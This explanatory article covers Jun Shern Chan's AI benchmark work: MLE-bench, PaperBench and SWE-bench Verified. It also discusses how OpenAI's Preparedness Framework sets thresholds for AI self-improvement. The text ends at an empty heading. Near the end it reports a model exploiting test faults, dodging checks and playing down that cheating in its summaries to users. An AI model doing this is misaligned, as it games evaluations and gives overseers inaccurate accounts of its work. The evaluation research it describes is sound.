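# Jun Shern Chan's research on measuring AI agents: MLE-bench, PaperBench, MACHIAVELLI and earlier papers

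## Who Jun Shern Chan is and why OpenAI tests ML engineering

Jun Shern Chan is an AI safety researcher who helps build tests of what AI systems can do. The main one is MLE-bench (2024), in which AI systems enter 75 past data-science contests. Chan also worked on PaperBench, in which AI systems try to reproduce published AI research, and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games that measures deception and power-seeking. MLE-bench and PaperBench come from OpenAI, and both help measure how close AI is to doing the work of the people who build it. OpenAI says its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers put in (Kahn, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, 2026).

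A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, running code and using tools, without human help. The scaffold is the program around the model that prompts it, gives it tools and decides what happens next. An agent's score depends heavily on the scaffold as well as the model. On a short version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

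### Career and credit

A June 2025 copy of Chan's personal site outlines Chan's career without dating the jobs. At Imperial College London, Chan won the Student Centenary Prize for an undergraduate thesis. Chan then worked on sensor calibration as a senior research engineer at Motional, a self-driving car company. Next, Chan did research at New York University's CILVR lab, at CHAI (the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley) and at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. After that, Chan did contract work for OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic risks.

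By June 2025 Chan had joined the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, a rival AI company, where the work is similar. In *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, Heaton (2025) says the team tries to find out whether models have critical capabilities, such as designing bioweapons, mounting large cyberattacks or improving themselves.

On the site, Chan expresses an interest in studying how advanced machine learning will affect society, and describes the recent work as evaluating the capabilities of frontier models (the most advanced ones) "to enable clear-eyed governance". Little else about Chan's personal views is public. Nearly all the other material is in papers with several authors, so its arguments should be attributed to the teams.

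Chan's name comes first of the twelve on MLE-bench by chance. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, mark seven of the twelve as equal contributors and say they randomized the order. The first author of a machine learning paper has usually done most of the work, so calling Chan the "lead author" overstates what the listing shows. On SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench, Chan is third of sixteen authors and one of six equal contributors. All six are also among the seven on MLE-bench, so the same small group built both tests.

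### The Preparedness Framework

The group was working under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy by which the company names in advance the abilities that could lead to severe harm, measures new models for them, and ties safeguards to the results. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, well before its models came near those abilities, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

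That first version had a category for "model autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. Software engineering skill was a key part of the category's Medium level, which is why OpenAI put so much effort into a coding test. MLE-bench came out while the same version was in effect. Chan and colleagues propose it as a measure of model autonomy and suggest using it for Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's similar policies too.

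OpenAI rewrote the policy in April 2025. It dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It also split up the model autonomy category. One part, AI Self-improvement, became one of three "Tracked Categories", next to biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines it as the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI moved the other parts, which cover acting for long stretches without human direction and surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown, to a list of risks for further study. OpenAI said it separated self-improvement because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be hard to track and might be impossible to undo, and because measuring self-improvement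 takes different tests.

A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". The baseline is what those researchers could do in 2024, so the threshold does not rise as everyday tools improve. No benchmark score converts directly into the output of a whole company, so somebody has to judge whether a model's results are equivalent to those of a good mid-career engineer.

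The Critical threshold is far higher. OpenAI defines it as fully automated AI research and gives two possible signs. One is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The other is a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks), with that pace kept up for several months. At Critical, the company commits to halting further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

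The requirements at High are modest by comparison. For self-improvement, OpenAI lists only stronger security controls, whereas for cybersecurity the same level also calls for safeguards against misuse and against misaligned behavior by the model. The lower threshold is meant to give OpenAI time to get its spending on safety research and security well advanced before a model reaches Critical. ailabwatch, an outside reader, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold "is not too high" and that models below it "aren't scary in this category". OpenAI has since placed GPT-6.2 Astra above that threshold, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

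OpenAI plans to change the policy again. In August 2026, it found that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then still in development, and said it would "evolve" the framework (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team Chan worked for. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) and said that research leaders for each risk area, including self-improvement, report to its head of safety.

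### From engineering skill to faster AI research

There is nothing dangerous about doing well in a data-science contest. The reason to test for it lies several steps further on.

AI researchers spend much of their day on ML engineering: preparing data, training models, running experiments and fixing what fails. Chan and colleagues picked the MLE-bench tasks to reflect the everyday skills of engineers at leading AI companies. If an agent could do this work alone, a researcher could try out an idea without finding a free week or a free colleague, and several agents could try several ideas at once. The High threshold describes roughly this situation.

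Some of those ideas will produce better models, which will be better engineers, so each round of experiments will go faster than the last. If this acceleration continues, progress could reach the pace of the Critical threshold. OpenAI worries that new capabilities and new risks, including the loss of human control over the system, would then appear faster than it could catch them with its present oversight.

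Engineering is a good place to look for early signs because it comes near the start of this chain and is easy to score. Evaluators can test how well a model trained by an agent predicts unseen data, but the worth of a research idea is much harder to measure. Under OpenAI's policy, too, a risk can become a Tracked Category only if the company can measure the capability behind it.

Each step of this argument could be weaker than it looks. Experiments need computing power as well as labor, and automated engineers add only labor. Knowing which experiments to try may be scarcer than the skill to run them. Contest tasks also come with a dataset and a fixed goal, while researchers often have to find both themselves. A high score on an engineering benchmark therefore shows that an AI agent has one of the abilities needed to automate research, but not how much it would speed research up.

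A safety team can learn more from a low score than from a high one. An agent that cannot train a decent image classifier unaided will not replace a mid-career research engineer. But this reasoning only works if the test measures what the model can really do, and GPT-4's jump from 2.7% to 28.3% suggests that tests often fail to do so. For a company that uses tests to decide when to add safeguards, a score that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. OpenAI also criticized SWE-bench for producing scores that were too low.

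### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench (2023) collects resolved issues, which are bug reports and requests for changes, from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. The edited code must then pass two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and passes once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that the rest of the software still works.

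The project's developers had written the tests for their own fix. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the issue described only a function that ignored a setting called "copy". To pass the test, the function had to warn users that the setting was being phased out, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a discussion the agent couldn't see, so a sensible fix would fail. Other issues were too vague for anyone to know what the developers wanted, and sometimes the software environment made correct code fail.

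To sort the good tasks from the bad, OpenAI hired 93 software developers, who went through 1,699 tasks drawn at random. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 for vagueness and for unfair tests, and a rating of 2 or more from any one of them was enough to throw it out. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct answer. In all, 68.3% of the tasks went. OpenAI conceded that so strict a rule would discard some good tasks too. From the remainder it kept as many of the long tasks as it could and filled the other places at random, up to 500. It released the result on August 13, 2024. (Chan's site puts it under 2023, which is the year of the original SWE-bench.)

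GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had solved 16% of the original benchmark with the best scaffold, and it solved 33.2% of the new subset. The subset leans toward easier tasks, which could explain the higher score, so the team also compared tasks of similar difficulty. Scores had risen within the difficulty bands too, as you would expect if the discarded tasks had been impossible rather than hard. The evidence is clearest for the easier tasks, because only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour, too few to conclude much about the harder ones.

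SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. Then progress slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were at fault. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks despite the checks done in 2024. Most often, the tests required code details that a correct solution did not need, or checked for features that the issue never mentioned.

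That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved all the remaining tasks but none of the flawed ones would score around 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

The other problem was contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. SWE-bench consists of public code that AI companies commonly train on. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not in the issue, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about what they had memorized. For at least some tasks, each model could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the problem.

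Unfair tests lower a score and remembered answers raise it, and nobody can tell from a figure like 80.9% how much each affected the result. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, now labels the benchmark "flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks from the same kind of source. Pass rates there rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. It attributed the problem to the source material, because developers write issues and tests for one another, often with a long conversation in between, and the two do not always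 work together as a test for someone who hasn't seen that conversation. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks from scratch.

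## MLE-bench: AI agents in 75 Kaggle competitions

Chan and colleagues released MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle contests, on October 10, 2024, two months after SWE-bench Verified. Kaggle organizers, unlike the developers behind SWE-bench's tasks, write for strangers, who need a full description of the task, the data and a clear scoring rule.

Kaggle is a website where companies and researchers post a dataset and a prediction problem, and anyone can compete to build the most accurate model. The organizers choose the metric in advance and withhold the answers for part of the data, the test set. During the contest, entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A separate private leaderboard decides the final ranking. The 75 contests in MLE-bench offered almost $2 million in prizes in total. In one, entrants predicted how mRNA vaccines degrade, and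 in another they looked for ink in scans of ancient scrolls.

### Building the benchmark

Chan and colleagues started with 5,673 completed Kaggle contests. They dropped the "Community" contests, whose quality Kaggle checks less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They wanted contests that require modern machine learning skills, have a complete description and use a metric they could compute themselves. They also avoided datasets that are popular outside Kaggle, because models are more likely to have seen them. At least two engineers approved each of the final 75, and the team set aside seven more for developing agents.

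The team graded each contest's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The estimate is under two hours for the 22 low-complexity contests, two to ten hours for the 38 medium ones, and more than ten hours for the 15 high ones. Many researchers run only the 22 easiest, known as MLE-bench Lite, because the full set is expensive.

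Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest ends. In those cases the team made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it, and wrote its own grading code. The team checked that Kaggle's sample submissions scored about the same on the old and new test sets. It expects agents' scores to be comparable with human ones, especially on average, but the comparison can be less reliable for individual contests. In the scroll contest, for example, the new test set is a single sample, one of three in the original training data.

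An agent gets the description, the data and a computer, and hands in a file of predictions. It can check whether the file is valid, but it doesn't learn its score. The predictions must come from a model that the agent builds, so it may not fill in answers from memory or look up other people's solutions. OpenAI used a language model to search the agents' logs for violations and a plagiarism detector to compare their code with popular public solutions. It found no cheating in the medal-winning runs of 2024.

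### How an agent wins a medal

The grader places the agent's score on the contest's private leaderboard, as if the agent had entered at the time, and awards medals by Kaggle's rules:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 places |
| 250–999 | Top 100 places | Top 50 places | Top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |
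| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 places, plus one per 500 teams |

In one contest, 1,688 teams predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Bronze went down to about 168th place (the top 10%) and silver to 84th (the top 5%). Gold went to the top 13, made up of the basic ten places and three more because of the number of teams, so an agent had to match the 13th-placed team to win it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) gives the scores for this contest, measured in log loss, which penalizes giving the right answer a low probability. A submission with no real model scores 1.096, a perfect one scores 0, and gold required 0.984. The 13th-placed team had closed only a tenth of the gap between the no-model score and a perfect one, so small improvements could decide who won a medal.

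The benchmark's main result is the medal rate, the percentage of attempts that win at least a bronze. Chan and colleagues meant this to be a demanding measure. When they checked in October 2024, only nine people had each won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests.

### The 2024 results

Each agent had 24 hours per contest and a machine with one Nvidia A10, a graphics processor (GPU) with 24 GB of memory. The team ran most agents three times on every contest, but ran o1-preview 16 times and GPT-4o with its best scaffold 36 times.

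MLE-bench tested three scaffolds. AIDE, built for Kaggle contests, has the model write several complete programs and run them. It then repairs the ones that crash and tries to improve the best one, as Ko, Wang and colleagues describe in *MLE-World* (2026). It chooses the best by scoring each program on a part of the training data that the program didn't train on. MLAB and OpenHands are general-purpose scaffolds that give the model tools and let it decide what to do.

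| Scaffold | Model | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| AIDE | GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| AIDE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| AIDE | Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| OpenHands | GPT-4o | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| MLAB | GPT-4o | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o's medal rate was about ten times higher with AIDE than with MLAB, although its share of valid submissions differed much less. One reason was that MLAB, like OpenHands, tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements until it reached the 24-hour limit or a cap on the number of programs.

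Many failures were basic. Agents submitted invalid files without using the checker, or ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory and ended the run. MLAB often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. Agents rarely accounted for how long their code would take to run.

o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at low-complexity contests, but in only 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high complexity. It averaged seven gold medals over the 75 contests, and a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this comparison literally, partly because some of the original contests didn't award medals at all.

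### More attempts, hardware and time

An agent may win a medal on one run and fail on the next. To find out how much extra attempts help, the team used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts wins a medal. If an agent has run n times on a contest and won c medals, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no medal. Suppose four of 16 runs won medals. For a single attempt, the chance of a medal is 1 − 12/16, or 25%. There are 12,870 ways to pick eight of the 16 runs, and 495 of them include none of the four medals, so the chance of at least one medal in eight attempts is 1 − 495/12,870, or about 96%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all contests.

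o1-preview rose from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. If it had had the same 16.9% chance in every contest, eight attempts would have brought it to about 77%. Its medals must have been concentrated in a limited set of contests, and in many of the others further attempts made little difference.

pass@k is also generous, because it counts a medal even if the agent couldn't have told which of its attempts was the good one. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, measured this problem with a newer model, GLM 5.2. When the model made several independent attempts and the best result on its own checks decided which to submit, it finished 6.8 percentile points below its best attempt.

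In 2024, GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 9.1% of attempts without a GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. The team looked through several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. Extending the time limit from 24 to 100 hours raised the medal rate from 8.7% to 11.8%. The agent won many of its medals in the first couple of hours, and the total sometimes fell later, when AIDE replaced a good solution with one that did worse on the hidden test.

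### Did the models already know the answers?

Kaggle winners often publish their methods, so a model's training data may describe a winning solution. The plagiarism detector can catch copied code but not a borrowed strategy, so Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o for contamination in two other ways.

Language models tend to give a higher probability to text they have seen in training. For each contest, the team took the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically by winners. It measured GPT-4o's familiarity with the contest as the average probability that the base model (the version before fine-tuning) gave to each token, or piece of a word, based on the text before it. If memory were inflating the scores, GPT-4o should have done better on more familiar contests, but the team found no correlation between familiarity and score.

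MLE-bench also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the contests' names, references to Kaggle and unnecessary background. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

These results make it unlikely that GPT-4o was simply reciting solutions to contests it recognized by name. They are weaker evidence against subtler effects. If it knew all 75 contests about equally well, comparing them would not reveal the effect of that knowledge. The rewriting also left clues. In the team's published example, a chemistry contest, the files and columns keep their original names, including the distinctive "scalar_coupling_constant". Chan and colleagues accept that subtler contamination is possible and do not guarantee that their findings will hold for later models. They suggest adding new contests regularly.

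Later models have had more opportunity to learn from Kaggle. Developers now train models for this kind of work. *MLExpert* (2026), for example, describes training on Kaggle-style tasks, after removing any that overlap with MLE-bench. Some scaffolds also supply outside knowledge. In *MLEvolve*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a list of suitable models for each type of problem, with advice drawn partly from competition platforms. A human entrant would read similar advice, but supplying it to an agent makes the agent's score depend partly on the quality of the list.

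Direct leaks of test data are a growing problem on other benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could write out complete test questions that were not in the prompt. Nobody has shown that such leaks explain recent MLE-bench scores, but the 2024 tests can't rule this out.

### Scores since 2024

On the official leaderboard, an agent using OpenAI's o3 reached 31.6% in May 2025, and one using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 59.6% that December. In April 2026 the top entry, Disarray, had 77.8%, but its developers had said it used label leakage, which means flaws in the task files that reveal the correct answers. The best entries not marked as using leakage were two systems at 61.3%. OpenAI lists leaks in four contests, which account for at most 5.3 percentage points, so they can't explain the whole gap. Disarray also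 combined four models from three companies.

In newer papers, Du and colleagues reported 65.3% in June with a 12-hour limit, and *ScienceFlow* (2026) reported 70.2% in August with a 24-hour limit. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48. A paper from October reported a higher rate on the full benchmark, although Chen, Peng and colleagues describe their 76.0% as the highest anyone has reported.

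In *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues reached 78.2% in six hours on an A10, the same type of GPU that OpenAI used in 2024. In their system, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 take turns working in a shared folder. Each hands over after at most five experiments, and the other continues from the saved files with an empty conversation history. Working alone, the better of the two reached 72.4%. On the 15 high-complexity contests, the pair won medals in 62.2% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for o1-preview.

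The basic failures of 2024 have largely gone, and Chen and colleagues' agent produced a valid submission in every contest. Elaborate scaffolds also help much less than they did. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four of them with a plain agent on 30 contests, using the same model, hardware and time limit. The plain agent was a model that could read and write files, run commands and use a few simple tools. With GLM 5.2, it won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best scaffold.

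Li and colleagues found that, on 16 contests, the ScienceFlow scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 16.7% to 25.0% but lowered the newer version, V4.1, from 77.1% to 68.8%. A likely reason is that developers now train models to plan, run and debug code themselves, work that scaffolds used to organize. Much of the rise in scores since 2024 therefore probably comes from better models.

Small differences between published scores mean little. Chen and colleagues ran their agent once per time limit, and the rise from 70.7% to 76.0% amounts to four medals. When Li and colleagues let GPT-5.6 go first instead of Claude, their result fell from 78.2% to 73.3%. Brilliantov and colleagues point out that published results nearly always come from different models and hardware, and that one system's lead over another can be smaller than the variation between runs of the same system. *Praxist* (2026) leaves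 the public leaderboard out of its comparisons for similar reasons.

### Flawed tasks and the trouble with medals

OpenAI lists eleven of the 75 contests as flawed. Four have leaks, meaning the agent's files contain information that gives away answers or makes a near-perfect score easy. Three others have such crowded leaderboards that the top score is barely better than the median, so a tiny improvement can move an agent from no medal to gold. The remaining four have technical faults, such as missing data or a badly constructed test set.

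OpenAI put off the repairs because they would have made new leaderboard entries incomparable with existing ones. It promised to make them all together in a version 2 and to mark the two versions separately on the leaderboard. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* reported results in November 2026 that still used OpenAI's unmodified data, including one contest with a leak. Brilliantov and colleagues themselves repaired the faulty tasks they used.

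The medal rate would leave out a lot of information even if the tasks were perfect. Ko and colleagues object that it gives no credit to an agent that climbs from last place to just below bronze, so progress on hard contests can go unseen. They instead use the percentile, the share of human entries that the agent beats. They also warn that medals can reverse the order of two agents. Chen and colleagues' results show a similar reversal between total medals and golds. Their agent has a higher medal rate than a rival called MARS+ (76.0% against 62.7%) but a lower gold rate (25.3% against 33.8%).

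The value of a medal also depends on how many teams took part. An agent can win bronze by placing 20th out of 50, but it has to beat 90% of the field in a contest with 1,688 teams. Chan and colleagues say Kaggle varies its thresholds so that a medal represents a similar achievement in contests of any size. They also publish the raw scores for each contest, although these are hard to combine because the metrics differ.

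Some medals are now very easy to win. In a 50-team contest to detect insults in online comments, a gold medal required a score of 0.833, on a metric where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), a program written by Gemma 12B, a small open model, scored 0.881 before the agents had made any improvements.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that older contests can be easier now because the original entrants didn't have today's tools. They therefore judge complexity by what an engineer would need today, and revise the labels as tools improve. This helps when comparing contests of low, medium and high complexity, but the medal thresholds are still based on the original entrants' scores. In 2024, agents won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones. Better tools could explain this, but so could contamination, since people have had longer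 to write about the older contests. The newer contests are also often harder.

Agents also have disadvantages. An agent normally has a day or less and gets no score until it has finished, while human entrants often had weeks or months and could see their scores on the public leaderboard as they made submissions.

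## PaperBench, and what the two tests say about automating AI research

Many of the Kaggle contests in MLE-bench are old and fairly simple by today's standards, and entrants never have to work from a research paper. Eight of the twelve people behind MLE-bench, including Chan, later helped build *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which gives AI agents 20 machine learning papers and tests how well they can rebuild the experiments from scratch. OpenAI released the benchmark in April 2025. Chan is fifth of its 13 authors and one of eight equal contributors.

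### How PaperBench works

The papers come from ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference, where the organizers selected them for talks or special mention. An agent gets a paper and some clarifications from its authors. It has to write all the code, plus a script that runs the experiments from beginning to end. It can browse the web, but it may not look at the authors' code or anyone else's replication. The team searched the logs for forbidden web addresses, found 10 violations in 646 runs and gave those runs a score of zero.

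When the agent has finished, the evaluators copy its work to a clean machine and run the script there. Only results from this run count, so an agent gains nothing by typing the paper's numbers into a results file beforehand. The evaluators allowed 12 hours for the run, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, so few of them can have repeated the experiments at anything near the original scale.

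To grade the work, the team broke the 20 papers down into 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria, which the agent doesn't see. One of each paper's original authors helped write its criteria, which took several weeks per paper. One paper is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when developers train it further. One of its code criteria requires the agent to have written a program that tests a certain model on a certain dataset. An execution criterion requires the fresh run to have recorded the prediction scores for every model and dataset. A result criterion requires those scores to show, as the paper found, that the predictions get worse without one component of the method.

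The criteria form a tree. Each paper divides into its main contributions, these divide into smaller parts, and the pass-or-fail criteria are at the ends of the branches. Every part has a weight for its importance compared with the parts beside it, and its score is the weighted average of whatever lies below it. Suppose a paper has two parts. The agent scores 50% on the main experiment, which has weight 3, and 100% on a side experiment with weight 1. The replication score is then

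$$\frac{3 \times 50\% + 1 \times 100\%}{3 + 1} = 62.5\%$$

With equal weights the score would be 75%, so an agent gains more by spending its time on the main experiment. The benchmark's overall result is the average over the 20 papers, which all count equally even though the smallest tree has 94 parts and criteria and the largest has 2,551.

An agent can score 20% on PaperBench without replicating any of the papers, because it also gets credit for code that looks right but never produces the paper's results. The team released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, that grades only the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on it, against 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. o1's scores on the two versions were only weakly correlated (0.48), so agents that write plausible code for a paper do not reliably get its experiments to work.

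Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the team used a language model, o3-mini, as the judge, at about $66 per attempt. For each criterion, the judge selects the ten most relevant files and marks the work as a pass or a fail. To check the judge, the team graded attempts at five papers by hand and compared the grades. The judge's F1 score was 0.83, where 1 is perfect and random guessing got 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that the humans also passed with the share of the humans' passes that the judge also passed.

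The judge's grades also differed from the humans' on about one criterion in six. Over hundreds of criteria, many of these errors will cancel out if they are random, but not if the judge consistently grades a certain style of work too highly. Starace and colleagues left testing the judge on submissions written to get undeserved credit to later research.

### The 2025 results

Each agent had 12 hours and one A10 GPU, and made three attempts at every paper. The team's main scaffold, BasicAgent, gave the model some tools and let it stop at any point. Most models stopped early, reporting that they had finished or met a problem they couldn't solve. A second scaffold, IterativeAgent, removed the option to stop and prompted the model to work in small steps.

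| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | not tested |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's, so o1 overtook Claude. Claude was the only model that had rarely stopped early, so it had less to gain. The team suspected that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might have outscored o1 again if the only change had been to stop it from quitting.

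The team also hired eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning. Working part-time, they made three attempts at each of four papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On three of the papers, the best attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 reached 26.6%. The comparison favours the humans a little, since it uses the best of their three attempts but an average for o1. The humans could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT.

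o1 was ahead at first. It wrote a lot of code in the first hour, while the humans were probably still reading the paper. After that its score hardly rose, and the humans overtook it after about 24 hours. On the full benchmark, tripling o1's time to 36 hours raised its score only from 24.4% to 26.0%.

The scoring probably contributed to this pattern, because an agent can earn credit for code almost immediately. To earn the rest, it has to run experiments, notice that a number is wrong and work out why. The logs showed that the models could write a sensible multi-step plan but then failed to carry it out. None of them thought about how best to use the time they had.

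These scores are now out of date. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, had beaten all its earlier models on ten of the 20 papers. More recent results come from a similar test in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, asks agents to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on six such tasks, a version of GPT-6 Astra without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

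### How OpenAI uses the two tests

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which reports safety tests of GPT-5.2-Codex at its release, used shortened versions of both benchmarks to measure self-improvement. MLE-bench-30 has 30 of MLE-bench's 75 contests, and PaperBench-10 has the ten papers that need the least data.

GPT-5.2-Codex set OpenAI's record on PaperBench-10 but did worse than the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on MLE-bench-30. OpenAI also tested it on code changes that its own staff had made, and on 20 problems that had each held up a major project for at least a day. It did about as well as earlier models on both. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold, which is the level of a good mid-career research engineer.

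PaperBench had gone from the list by July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced a new set of five tests, saying that models had nearly maxed out one of the old ones and that another contained problems nobody could solve under the test conditions. In the new tests, agents:

- find 41 real bugs and other faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days
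- write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- speed up the training of a small language model
- improve an existing model on a chosen benchmark within five hours
- enter 72 machine learning contests, in a test called MLE-Bench Revised.

MLE-Bench Revised keeps the most informative of the original contests and replaces the rest with contests from 2025 and 2026, which models are less likely to have seen in training. Agents can check their score on the hidden data up to three times, somewhat as human entrants can check the public leaderboard. Instead of medals, agents receive a percentile rank among strong solutions that OpenAI has AI systems produce with extra computing power. This avoids comparing today's agents with people who had older tools, but it removes the human reference point from the score, even though the High threshold is about human engineers. OpenAI also says the new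 version is closer to its ceiling than the original was.

None of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High. GPT-6 Astra took the same five tests in September and solved 32 of the 41 debugging problems (78.05%), still below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. According to the newsletter Latent Space, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called GPT-6 Astra the automated AI research intern he had wanted. The two assessments are compatible, because an intern is well short of a mid-career engineer.

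In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which crossed the threshold, and GPT-6.2 Sol, which stayed below it, EconoTimes reported. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess the High level from those included only for information.

### Does a high score mean automated research?

Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a model able to solve "a large fraction of MLE-bench" could likely carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks. Starace and colleagues made a similar prediction about models that score highly on PaperBench. The first prediction can now be partly tested, since the best agents win medals in over three quarters of the MLE-bench contests.

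The reasoning is that the engineering skills needed for contests also apply to problems that nobody has turned into a contest. The debugging results support this. The 41 faults arose in real research, and an agent has to search through large amounts of code and experimental data to find the cause. In six of the problems, the agent has to discover a model's bad behavior, or a flaw in the model's training environment, without a hint about what to look for.

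But Chan and colleagues also conceded that contests leave out part of the job, since real AI research often starts without a clear problem, clean data or a metric. PaperBench covers more of the job, but not the beginning, because the agent gets the question, the method and the expected answer from the paper. The idea is also already known to work, because the paper was successful. Researchers spend much of their time on ideas that fail, and have to decide when to give up.

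This greatly affects the speed of research. Suppose engineering takes up 60% of a project and agents make it ten times faster. The project then takes 46% of its original time, 40% for the other work and 6% for engineering, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. For the project to go much faster than that, agents would also have to speed up the choice of experiments and the interpretation of results, and the company might need more computing power.

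A high score can also come from cheating. METR, an independent evaluator, caught GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting faults in its tests or breaking their rules so often that it did not consider its main measurement of the model's abilities robust. METR used other evidence to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. The UK AI Security Institute built ImpossibleMLEBench, a test in which it tells a model to aim for impossibly good scores on machine learning tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took elaborate steps to avoid the checks it expected. It described this as cheating in its private reasoning, but often played that down or left it out in its summaries for the user.

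### RSI Bench

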